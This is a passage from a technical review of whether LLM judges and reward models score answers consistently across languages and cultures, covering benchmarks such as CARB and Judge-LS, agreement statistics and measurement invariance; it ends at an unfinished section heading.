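In open chat, whether cultures agree on the better answer depends largely on how much the two answers differ in quality. A strong model's answer is likely to beat a very weak model's answer in almost every respect, so many labels in RewardBench's Chat section should hold across cultures. Two good answers are more likely to involve a trade-off, such as warmth against brevity. As developers make benchmarks harder by choosing closer pairs, the labels may depend more on who the annotators are.

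Safety items often involve a trade-off by design, because a refusal gives up helpfulness for caution. PRISM participants gave refusals significantly lower ratings, and some of the native speakers who checked M-RewardBench also preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. The labels are weakest for etiquette questions that don't specify where the person is.

### CARB, a cultural benchmark for reward models

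*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB), for questions where culture does matter. Its 8,576 prompts, in ten languages, cover cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. Each prompt has one chosen and three rejected answers, so guessing gets 25%.

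Strong models wrote CARB's chosen answers using the prompt and a reference text about the right culture. For the rejected answers, models were given a text about the wrong culture. Three annotators checked 200 prompts per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time. Because the answers were made this way, CARB mostly tests whether an evaluator notices that an answer is wrong for a culture. It is less suited to questions that people within a culture disagree on. It also treats Arabic, Spanish and English as one culture each, which ArabPref suggests is too simple.

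The table shows the accuracy of two judges, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, and two reward models:

| Evaluator | English | German | Arabic | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 71.5% | 83.4% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.5% | 85.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Reward Gemma 2 27B | 75.9% | 78.1% | 67.6% | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 77.5% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

Three of the four evaluators did better in German than in English, but the German and English questions aren't parallel, so the German ones may be easier. The judges did best overall, though the reward models beat them in English. Evaluators did well on safety and worst on values.

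Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained chatbots with 17 reward models and tested the chatbots on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on CARB explained over 60% of the variation in the chatbots' performance, while their scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. CARB had an advantage because its questions resemble the tasks. Still, a high score on M-RewardBench appears to be poor evidence that a reward model will improve a chatbot's knowledge of other cultures.

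Another experiment tested which changes to an answer most affect evaluators' scores, using 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets. The researchers compared the effect of changing a central cultural fact with the effects of three changes they considered superficial: removing the name of the culture, rephrasing the answer and changing its language. Changing the fact had the largest effect on scores from the best reward model and the two best judges. The superficial changes had a larger effect on the weaker evaluators' scores.

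A change of language isn't always superficial, however. Someone who asks a question in Arabic and receives an answer in Spanish has a good reason to be dissatisfied. The same problem affects CARB's test of whether translated answers get equal scores. The researchers kept each prompt in its original language, translated the answers and converted the gap between scores into a measure of consistency:

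consistency = exp(−k × size of the gap)

Here k sets how quickly consistency falls as the gap grows, and equal scores give a consistency of 1. The better reward models were more consistent, but none was free of language bias. The best was fairly consistent with Chinese prompts, while two others favoured answers in English. These gaps can reflect both an unjustified preference for one language and a correct penalty for answering in the wrong language. Translating the prompt along with the answer would remove that penalty.

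### Differences that shouldn't count

Some standards arguably shouldn't vary by culture. If most people in a country believed a false claim about vaccines, an accurate answer would still be better. Helping someone harm a third person also doesn't become acceptable because a local majority approves. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback, since people can prefer answers that go against their own interests or other people's.

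This is a good reason to keep some labels fixed, but fixing them changes what the benchmark measures. If an item rewards refusal regardless of local opinion, it tests whether an evaluator follows a safety policy. The developers define that construct, so it can be the same in every language. They then have to defend the policy on its merits, and they can't present the results as evidence of what Hindi speakers prefer.

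Where preferences are supposed to count, researchers have to find out whether a disagreement is real. Different patterns suggest different explanations:

| What researchers observe | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| The same bilingual people choose differently in Hindi and English | The translation changed the answers, or people apply different norms in each language |
| People in Egypt and Lebanon choose differently after reading the same Arabic text | Norms differ, or the samples differ in age, education or religion |
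| People disagree as much within each country as between countries | Individual taste |
| People change their choice when they see the item again | Inconsistent ratings |

Outside evidence can help decide between a row's explanations. If people who choose the reply about faith are also more religious, they probably understood it and meant their choice. Changing the method can help too. Van de Vijver and Tanzer imagine a survey of young people's attitudes to soft drugs in France and the Netherlands. In face-to-face interviews, the French might sound more disapproving because their laws are stricter. If the gap shrank in an anonymous questionnaire, some of it was due to the interviews.

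Statistical corrections can remove real differences along with errors. Oh and colleagues train reward models for individual countries but give less weight to choices that a general reward model scores well below the rejected answer, partly because these are more likely to be mistakes. In the simplest version of their formula, a choice scored one point below the rejected answer gets 37% of the normal weight. This limits the influence of careless or harmful ratings, but it also reduces the influence of real differences when a country's preferences differ sharply from the majority's.

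A multi-group factor model, the standard test of invariance in psychology, could show whether people in different countries use the same qualities to judge an answer. No one appears to have published such a model for preference ratings of chatbot answers. The nearest examples concern other attitudes. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a scale of support for military AI passed the metric test across nine countries. It failed the scalar test when support was treated as a single construct, as the comparative fit index fell by 0.015. When lethal and non-lethal uses were separated, the index fell by 0.009, just within the usual limit.

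PRISM contains some of the necessary data. After each conversation, participants rated qualities such as factuality and writing, but only for their favourite model, and most scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to analyse. Many countries also had too few participants to analyse separately. Community Alignment has more people per country, but it records choices rather than ratings of separate qualities. A new study could have several hundred people in each country rate the same good and bad answers on the same qualities.

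## Whether judges tell better from worse equally well in every language

A judge has metric invariance if the same improvement in an answer raises its score by the same amount in every language. That amount is the judge's loading. Suppose a judge gives a good English answer 4.5 out of 5 and a flawed one 2.5, but gives faithful Hindi translations of them 4.0 and 3.0. The gap is two points in English and one in Hindi, so the judge's loading in Hindi is half as large. The judge still ranks the good answer first in Hindi, but random errors will reverse the order more often than in English.

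To test this directly, researchers would have a judge score the same range of good and bad answers in several languages and compare how steeply its scores rise with quality (the loading). Most published studies measure accuracy or agreement instead. Accuracy is an indirect measure because it can fall even when the loading hasn't. Agreement, the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict in two languages, is even less direct, because a judge that makes the same mistakes in both languages agrees with itself perfectly. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also notes that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily consistent, so one judge may be more consistent than another simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

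### English items in Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, presents a test called Judge-LS (LS for "language-switching"). It uses LLMBar, a set of 419 English preference items in which one response objectively follows the instruction better. Of these, 319 are adversarial, designed to mislead evaluators. Yin had GPT-4.1 Mini translate every item into Chinese and write a version that mixes Chinese and English, as bilingual people often do. Yin instructed the model to keep every mistake so that the labels would stay valid.

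Four judges compared the two responses in each version, once in each order, and could also declare a tie. Each judge then compared the better English response with its own Chinese translation, which brought the total to 13,408 verdicts. The table gives the results for English and Chinese, with ties counted as half right:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed with the language | Verdicts that changed with answer order, in English |
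|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

The mixed version gave similar results, with flip rates of 10.7% to 12.9%. Every judge was most accurate in English.

We can work out the direction of the flips from the published figures. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 14.1% of verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in Chinese, and accuracy fell by 6.2 points when ties counted as wrong. So about 10% of its verdicts must have gone from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. Random variation that was equally strong in both languages would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so it can't explain this imbalance.

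Yin's results were statistically significant for all four judges. But the tests counted the two orders of each item as separate observations, which overstates the amount of evidence. DeepSeek's result was closest to the usual threshold (p = 0.011 for Chinese) and might not pass a stricter test.

If all the items had the same quality gap, the drops in accuracy would mean that the loading multiplied by the quality gap, divided by the noise, was 11% lower in Chinese for DeepSeek and 24% lower for GPT-4.1 Mini. That would matter to anyone who uses these judges in Chinese, but a difference in the loading, the quality gap or the noise could have caused this.

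No bilingual person checked the translations, so they may have changed the quality gap between the two responses. An automatic check flagged 19 items whose length or numbers had changed a lot, and without them the flip rates were still 9.1% to 13.8%. But this check would miss a translation that corrected a mistake in the worse response.

The judges were less accurate in Chinese, but they didn't favour English answers when they compared a response with its own translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of these comparisons, and in the rest all four judges chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku leaned most strongly, choosing the Chinese version in 15.0% of its verdicts and the English one in 2.6%. These comparisons bear on the intercept more than the loading. Many of the ties may also be uninformative, because a judge that sees both texts can recognise a translation and call a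 tie, which it can't do when it grades each text alone.

### Repeat and paraphrase baselines

Changing the language from English to Chinese altered 12.7% of verdicts on average, while swapping the order of the two English responses altered 12.1%. A flip rate of 11% to 14% is therefore ordinary for these judges, and attributing all of it to language would be a mistake.

The order of the responses also mattered more outside English. Swapping them changed 14.9% of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixed version. We would expect this if the quality difference influenced the judges less in those versions, so that position settled more of the close cases. A lower loading could weaken that influence, as could a translation that made the two responses more alike.

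Giving the judge exactly the same prompt twice would be a better baseline for language flips, though, because the order swap adds position bias to any random variation in the judge's verdicts. Yin ran the judges at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. In principle this makes the output repeatable, but small differences in how a provider's computers process a request can still change a verdict.

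*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation for GPT-4.1 Mini, one of Yin's four judges, using 29 pairs of English answers. At temperature 0, an average of 7.9% of its verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Two single runs would disagree more often, about 10% of the time when estimated from the published figures, because either run could be the one that differs from the most common verdict. Yin's flip rate for the same judge was 14.4%.

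The two studies aren't fully comparable. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, which the judges rated above 9 out of 10 on average, and varied their order at random between runs. Both choices increase disagreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier repeat tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0. Translation could account for only about 4 of the 14.4 points if Yagubyan's result is the baseline, but more than 9 if the earlier tests are.

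A repeat baseline isn't enough by itself, because translation also rewords the text, and an English paraphrase might have changed some of the same verdicts. Judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, show how to separate the effect of wording from random variation. They gave 25 judges 880 English items with two wordings of the grading instruction, and ran each wording twice. They subtracted each judge's agreement between identical prompts from its agreement between the two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

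The difference is not interpreted when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts, because a very erratic judge has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes and so can look insensitive to wording.

The same design would work for translation if researchers also paraphrased the items. For example, a judge might repeat its verdicts on the original English 95% of the time when given the same text again, 90% when given an English paraphrase and 86% when given a Chinese translation. Rewording would then account for 5 points of lost agreement and the change of language for another 4. Judge-LS has neither a repeat nor a paraphrase baseline, so its flip rates are upper limits on the effect of language.

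### Agreement across 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence that judges are inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B on five sets of parallel texts. The sets covered question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. The judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, and in a separate test graded them from 1 to 5.

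Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several raters. Here each language counts as a rater. The formula corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same item that match. If a share p of all verdicts is "correct", chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If half of a judge's verdicts are "correct", chance agreement is 50%, so if its verdicts match 80% of the time, its kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

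The reported average kappa was about 0.3, though the individual results in the paper average less, 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades. Kappa can be close to zero even when almost all the verdicts match, if nearly all of them are "correct". That may apply here, because every answer the judges saw was a reference answer, the one that the test set treats as right, so a good judge should have said "correct" nearly every time.

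Fu and Liu don't report raw agreement, but we can calculate it from their accuracy and kappa. Because all the answers were supposed to be right, accuracy is also the share of "correct" verdicts. These are the figures for two judges on XQuAD, the question-answering set:

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Chance agreement (calculated) | Raw agreement (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95.4% | 96% |
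| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 66.9% | 69% |

Both kappas look poor, but GPT-3.5's verdicts matched across the two languages in 96% of comparisons and Llama's in only 69%. That is a large difference for a user who cares about getting the same verdict in both languages.

GPT-3.5's low kappa shows that its rare errors mostly fell on different items in different languages. When it rejected a reference answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only about 16% of the time. A judge that accepted every reference answer in every language would be perfect on this test, but its kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

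Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had the same problem when they collected more than a million grades from four judges in 27 languages. Most of the answers were again references, and kappa fell towards zero even though raw agreement was substantial. They attribute the low kappa to its correction for chance rather than to real disagreement.

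Fleiss' kappa also treats grades of 4 in one language and 5 in another as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. This probably explains part of why kappa is lower for grades.

Besides the problem with kappa, this study is hard to use as a test of metric invariance because its reference answers are all supposed to be good. Researchers can't estimate a loading from answers at one level of quality. A judge that approved every answer would reach 100% accuracy here, even though it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one in any language.

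Some of Fu and Liu's comparisons are still useful as warnings. Judges' verdicts matched their English ones more closely in European languages such as Spanish and German than in lower-resource languages. Llama's verdicts on mathematics answers in Telugu and English had a kappa of only 0.002. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32, but a more detailed grading scale didn't help.

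Fu and Liu also propose an ensemble that takes the majority verdict of the three open models, Llama, Qwen and Aya. They compare it with the least consistent of the three, because a user might unknowingly pick that one. The ensemble had a higher kappa in 8 of 10 comparisons, but it beat the most consistent model in only 2 of 10. Voting therefore gives some protection against a bad choice of judge, but a developer who can test the judges first may do better with one of them.

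### Tests with good and bad answers

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) shares an author with Fu and Liu's earlier study but avoided that study's main weakness. It paired each question at random with its right answer or a wrong one, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. On XCOPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, GPT-4.1 was right 82.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 85.5%. Both judges had a kappa of 0.18.

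These figures are hard to reconcile. If the accuracy of 82.8% is an average over many languages, two verdicts on the same item should match at least about 70% of the time, even if the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the items. Chance agreement is about 50% when half the answers being judged are wrong, so kappa should be close to 0.4 or higher. The researchers may have calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right, instead of from the verdict itself. Chance agreement would then be about 72%, and a kappa of 0.18 would mean that roughly 77% of verdicts matched.

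Fu and Lu also provide a rough baseline for the effect of repetition alone. They collected several verdicts on each XCOPA item, either by asking repeatedly in one language or by asking once in each of several languages, and counted the items with at least one correct verdict. This count soon stopped rising with extra repeats in one language but kept rising with extra languages.

They conclude that different languages bring out complementary judgements. But this way of counting rewards any disagreement. A judge that guessed at random in five languages would be right at least once on 97% of yes-or-no items. The result better supports the more modest claim that changing the language produces more variation than repeating the prompt. Without a paraphrase baseline, we can't tell how much of the extra variation comes from rewording.

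Another approach is to compare judges with people who rate answers of varying quality. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between judges and people was 0.49 for choices between two answers and 0.31 for direct grades. Agreement on choices was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, which is consistent with a lower loading in those languages. However, human raters may also have agreed less with one another in those languages, which would limit how well any judge could match them.

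Mehrabi and colleagues compared their four judges with human ratings of about 12,600 translations involving African languages. The rank correlations were between 0.22 and 0.46. When the researchers wrote the instructions in the language of the translation, Gemma 3 27B reached 0.455 but Aya Expanse only 0.219. A prompt that helps one judge tell good translations from bad ones may therefore not suit another. The study pools the languages for these correlations, so they don't show in which languages the judges agreed most with the human ratings.

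Gureja and colleagues found that no evaluator's verdicts in the other languages of M-RewardBench fully matched its verdicts in English. Most of the disagreement was in the Chat section.

### Dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, compared three related languages without translating any answers. Six chatbots wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Their instructions included details, such as the company's industry and the customer's problem, drawn from the same lists for every language. GPT-5 Mini then scored 100 conversations per chatbot in each language.

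The argument is that a judge that works the same way in all three languages should rank the chatbots in much the same order in each. Chung and Freienthal measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. "Label recovery" in the table means that the judge had to work out the original instructions, such as the industry, from the conversation.

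| Quality scored | Estonian and Finnish | Estonian and Hungarian | Finnish and Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Readability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Label recovery | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were largely stable. Chung and Freienthal conclude that judges can assess such surface features across languages but cannot reliably assess coherence.

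However, the coherence result is doubtful. The average coherence scores listed in the paper rank the chatbots in nearly the same order in all three languages. Between any two languages, at most one of the 15 pairs of chatbots changes order. The paper also reports conflicting values of tau for Finnish and Hungarian, −0.17 in the main text and 0.28 in the appendix. Three of the chatbots scored between 2.89 and 2.99 out of 3 in every language, so chance could easily change their order in a sample of 100 conversations.

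Label recovery did produce very different rankings, but the conversations may be the reason. GPT-5 Mini identified 62% of the labels in GPT-4.1 Mini's Estonian conversations and 34% in its Finnish ones. GPT-4.1 Mini may have followed its instructions less closely in Finnish. When Chung and Freienthal gave the Finnish conversations to five other judges, all recovered about the same share of the labels. This makes a fault specific to GPT-5 Mini less likely, and is what we would expect if the conversations lacked the information needed to recover the labels.

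The design holds the chatbots' instructions constant but not the quality of their writing. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't completely rule out differences in quality. They argue that the conversations were comparable because an automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave nearly the same results in each language. But that measure compares one chatbot's conversations with each other, so it captures how varied they are rather than their quality. Native speakers rated only the Estonian conversations, so there is no human ranking for Finnish or Hungarian.

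The researchers did rule out one other explanation, the language of the judge's instructions. When they had a native speaker translate the instructions into Estonian, no chatbot's average score changed by more than 0.11 points.

Even the stable rankings don't establish metric invariance, which requires equal loadings, meaning that the same difference in quality between chatbots produces the same difference in scores in each language. If the judge's grammar scores responded half as strongly to quality in Hungarian as in Estonian, the best chatbot would still come first and the worst last. Another difficulty is that nearly all the English conversations scored close to the maximum for coherence, and a judge with no higher scores to give looks insensitive to quality.

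### Direct tests and newer judges

Researchers already have the statistical tools for a direct test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge as a measuring instrument. It first checks whether the judge's estimates of quality stay stable when the prompt changes and how much of their variation is error. It then compares only the judges that pass with people. A multilingual version could estimate a separate loading for each language if bilingual people first confirmed that the translated answers were equally good.

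Benchmark results give some reason to expect that judges' ability to tell better from worse varies by language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the discrimination of translated mathematics questions, the benchmark counterpart of the loading, had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages.

The existing results also come from older or smaller models. Fu and Liu's judges date from 2024 or earlier. Yin used inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the strongest judges in Fu and Lu's study were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No one appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026.

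Newer judges will probably lose less accuracy in other languages. In Yin's study, the most accurate judge in English also had the smallest drop in Chinese, 2.7 points. In Fu and Lu's study, GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on a test of story endings, compared with 74.5% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. But on tests this easy, a strong judge can rank nearly every pair correctly even if its loading is lower in some languages. Researchers would need answers closer in quality to detect the lower loading.

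## Whether the same score means the same quality in every language

If an evaluator has scalar invariance, equally good answers get the same average score in every language. Pairwise accuracy can't show whether this holds, so researchers have to compare the scores directly. In the most extensive comparison so far, Zhou and colleagues had evaluators score the same answers in 23 languages. Answers in languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores.

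### The same answers in 23 languages

The study used 100 items from each of RewardBench's four sections, along with their translations from M-RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected responses, because the scores of chosen responses vary less. Four judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) graded each response from 1 to 5, following instructions in the response's language. Four reward models scored the same responses. Each has its own scale, so Zhou and colleagues standardised the rewards before averaging them.

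These are the averages for some of the languages:

| Language | Judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | −0.14 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores for Hindi and Italian differ by about half a point, a large gap on a scale that spans only four points. The reward models' average scores tended to be higher for languages with a smaller share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive (rank correlation −0.81). This association was weaker for the judges.

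All four judges scored Hindi higher than English, by about 0.3 to 0.6 points, but not all of them favoured lower-resource languages in general. M-Prometheus, the only one trained specifically to evaluate text in many languages, gave English its fourth-highest average, 2.92, and Arabic only 2.57. The reward models also agreed only partly on the order of the languages. The correlation between language averages was 0.59 even for two that share a Llama base model, and close to zero for some other pairs of evaluators.

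"Lower-resource" is also relative here. M-RewardBench puts Hindi, Arabic and Persian in the same high-resource class as English, and every other language it covers is in that class or the next one down. The results may not extend to languages such as Yoruba or Quechua, which have far less text.

### One cutoff for every language

To test how the shifts would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues set a single cutoff at the median score for each evaluator and section. If language made no difference, about half of the responses would pass in every language. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates averaged 33 percentage points and reached 43 on Chat Hard.

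Pass rates could differ widely between languages even for evaluators with high pairwise accuracy. The reward model Skywork Llama 3.1 8B passed 23% of the Safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although its accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Where accuracy was above 95%, pass rates still differed by up to 34 points.

Zhou and colleagues overstate accuracy slightly when they describe it as uniformly high. The eight evaluators averaged between 80% and 91% on Chat and Safety, and one reward model's accuracy on Chat fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew. Checking accuracy would have revealed that drop, but not the gap between English and Ukrainian.

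They warn that harmful content in lower-resource languages is more likely to get through a filter. The pass rates are only indirect evidence for this, because the published rates for the Safety section combine two kinds of rejected response: harmful answers and needless refusals of harmless requests. A real safety filter would also probably have a stricter cutoff than the median, which could make the gap larger or smaller.

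Two newer judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Section | Highest minus lowest language average | Rank correlation with web share | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 20 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Chat Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14 points |
| Qwen3 32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 33 points |
| Qwen3 32B | Chat Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 30 points |

Qwen3 showed the shift even though it reasoned before giving each grade. Zhou and colleagues call both models frontier judges, but they date from 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

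### Uncertainty as an explanation

Language models give higher scores in lower-resource languages, even though they usually perform worse in them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models have a less precise standard for good text in unfamiliar languages and therefore score more leniently.

They measured uncertainty by how surprising the base model found each response. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. The surprise of a response, or its negative log-likelihood (NLL), is

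NLL = −Σ log P(token given the prompt and the tokens before it)

A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.7 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. Zhou and colleagues used the total because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens, so averaging per token hides the difference between languages. For one base model, the total averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the average per token was about 34 in both.

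Languages with higher surprise got higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues averaged over all four reward models and all sections. Measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities gave similar results. For example, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgements of each response from each of two judges and measured how much these differed in meaning. Languages where the judgements differed more had higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

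To find out whether uncertainty accounts for the whole shift, they split each score into four parts:

score = content of the response + β × NLL + language baseline + error

The coefficient β is the change in score for each unit of surprise. The language baseline is whatever shift remains once uncertainty is taken into account. Zhou and colleagues fitted three regressions, one with surprise alone, one with language alone and one with both. If uncertainty were the whole explanation, adding language to surprise wouldn't improve the predictions. The table gives the share of the variation in Chat Hard scores that each regression explained:

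| Reward model | Surprise alone | Language alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 16.1% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

For the Skywork Llama model, language explained far more than surprise did. Across all reward models and sections, adding language improved the predictions by more than chance would explain in 15 of 16 cases.

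They also compared responses within a single language. A model that inflates scores when uncertain should give higher scores to more surprising responses, but the results were inconsistent. The URM model gave surprising responses higher scores in all 23 languages on Safety and lower scores in all 23 on Chat Hard.

These regressions leave out the first term of the equation, the content of the response, so they mix comparisons between different responses with comparisons between versions of the same response. A long response has a higher total surprise because it has more tokens, so some of the apparent effect of uncertainty may be an effect of length. Zhou and colleagues could have avoided this by comparing each response only with its own translations. Uncertainty is a plausible partial cause, but languages with little web text also tend to have higher surprise, and 23 languages are too few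 to separate these influences with confidence.

### How people use rating scales

People also use rating scales differently. Some tend to agree with a statement whatever it says (acquiescence), and others prefer the ends of the scale (extreme responding). In the linear model, acquiescence raises the intercept of a favourable statement. Extreme responding stretches scores away from the middle, much as a larger loading would.

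Such habits can reverse a comparison between countries. For *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for decades. The respondents also rated how much say imaginary people had, including a man who lacks clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with these ratings, the Mexicans came out as having more say.

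The descriptions worked as anchors because everyone rated the same ones. Parallel responses can also anchor evaluators' scores if the translations are equally good.

The judges scored Japanese answers higher than English ones. Zhou and colleagues compare their results to restaurant reviews, where 3.5 is an excellent score on the Japanese site Tabelog and 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States. Judges might have learned rating habits from their training text, but copying these habits would have led them to score Japanese answers lower than English ones.

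Language models also answer questionnaires about themselves differently in different languages. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on psychological scales in eight languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. This difference looks more like an effect of what the training text says than of a general tendency to agree.

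### A higher intercept or a lower loading

Extreme responding could also explain the main result. An evaluator that uses a wider range of scores in English than in Hindi will look harsh in English whenever the responses are bad, and Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected responses. They interpret the higher Hindi scores as generosity, or a higher intercept, but a lower loading in Hindi could produce the same scores. They don't consider this possibility, so what follows is an inference from their published figures.

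Suppose the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1 in English. The table compares two possible explanations for Hindi, one with an intercept of 0.4 and a loading of 1, and the other with an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.8:

| Quality of the response | English score | Hindi score, higher intercept | Hindi score, lower loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (bad) | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| +2 (good) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

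The bad response scores 0.4 higher in Hindi under both explanations, so we can't distinguish them by scoring only bad responses. The good response scores 0.4 higher in Hindi if the intercept is higher, but 0.4 lower if the loading is lower. Scoring the chosen responses as well would therefore show which explanation is correct.

Some published results favour a lower loading. After Zhou and colleagues removed the differences in average score between languages, the standard deviation of the rewards was largest in English, at 5.92, and smallest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. The ratio is close to the 0.8 in the example. Accuracy also tended to be lower in these languages. For instance, the Skywork Llama model ranked 99% of Chat pairs correctly in English and 83% in Hindi, as we would expect if good and bad responses got more similar scores in Hindi. Neither result is conclusive,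 because both also depend on noise and on how much the responses differ in quality.

The section averages offer a further check. A higher intercept would add the same amount to rejected responses in every section, while a lower loading would add most where the responses score worst. These are the reward models' averages:

| Section | English | Hindi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
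| Reasoning | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Chat Hard | −0.82 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Safety | −2.15 | −1.02 | 1.13 |

The difference is small in the two sections where the English responses scored well and large in the two where they scored badly. This pattern fits a lower loading in Hindi better than a constant shift. The reward models may have failed to detect off-topic Chat Hard answers or dangerous Safety answers in Hindi.

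The judges' averages show a different pattern. They scored Hindi responses 0.42 points higher than English ones on Chat, where grades were highest, and 0.32 higher on Safety, where grades were lowest. The differences on Reasoning and Chat Hard were 0.33 and 0.75. This is closer to a constant shift, so the more natural explanation is that the judges graded Hindi more generously. Four section averages are weak evidence in either case, because the sections differ in subject as well as in quality.

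Under both explanations, scalar invariance fails and a single cutoff treats the languages unequally. Either way, a filter lets through too many bad Hindi answers. But it blocks fewer good ones if it scores Hindi answers too high, and may block more if it is less sensitive to quality in Hindi.

Machine translation may also have contributed. Gureja and colleagues translated the responses with Google Translate, which could have corrected some of the flaws in the bad English responses. The translations would then deserve higher scores. This might help explain why English came last with the reward models, but not why Greek scored so far above Spanish, unless Google Translate removed many more flaws in Greek. Bilingual readers could check by comparing the quality of the rejected responses in English and in translation.

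### Translations of known quality

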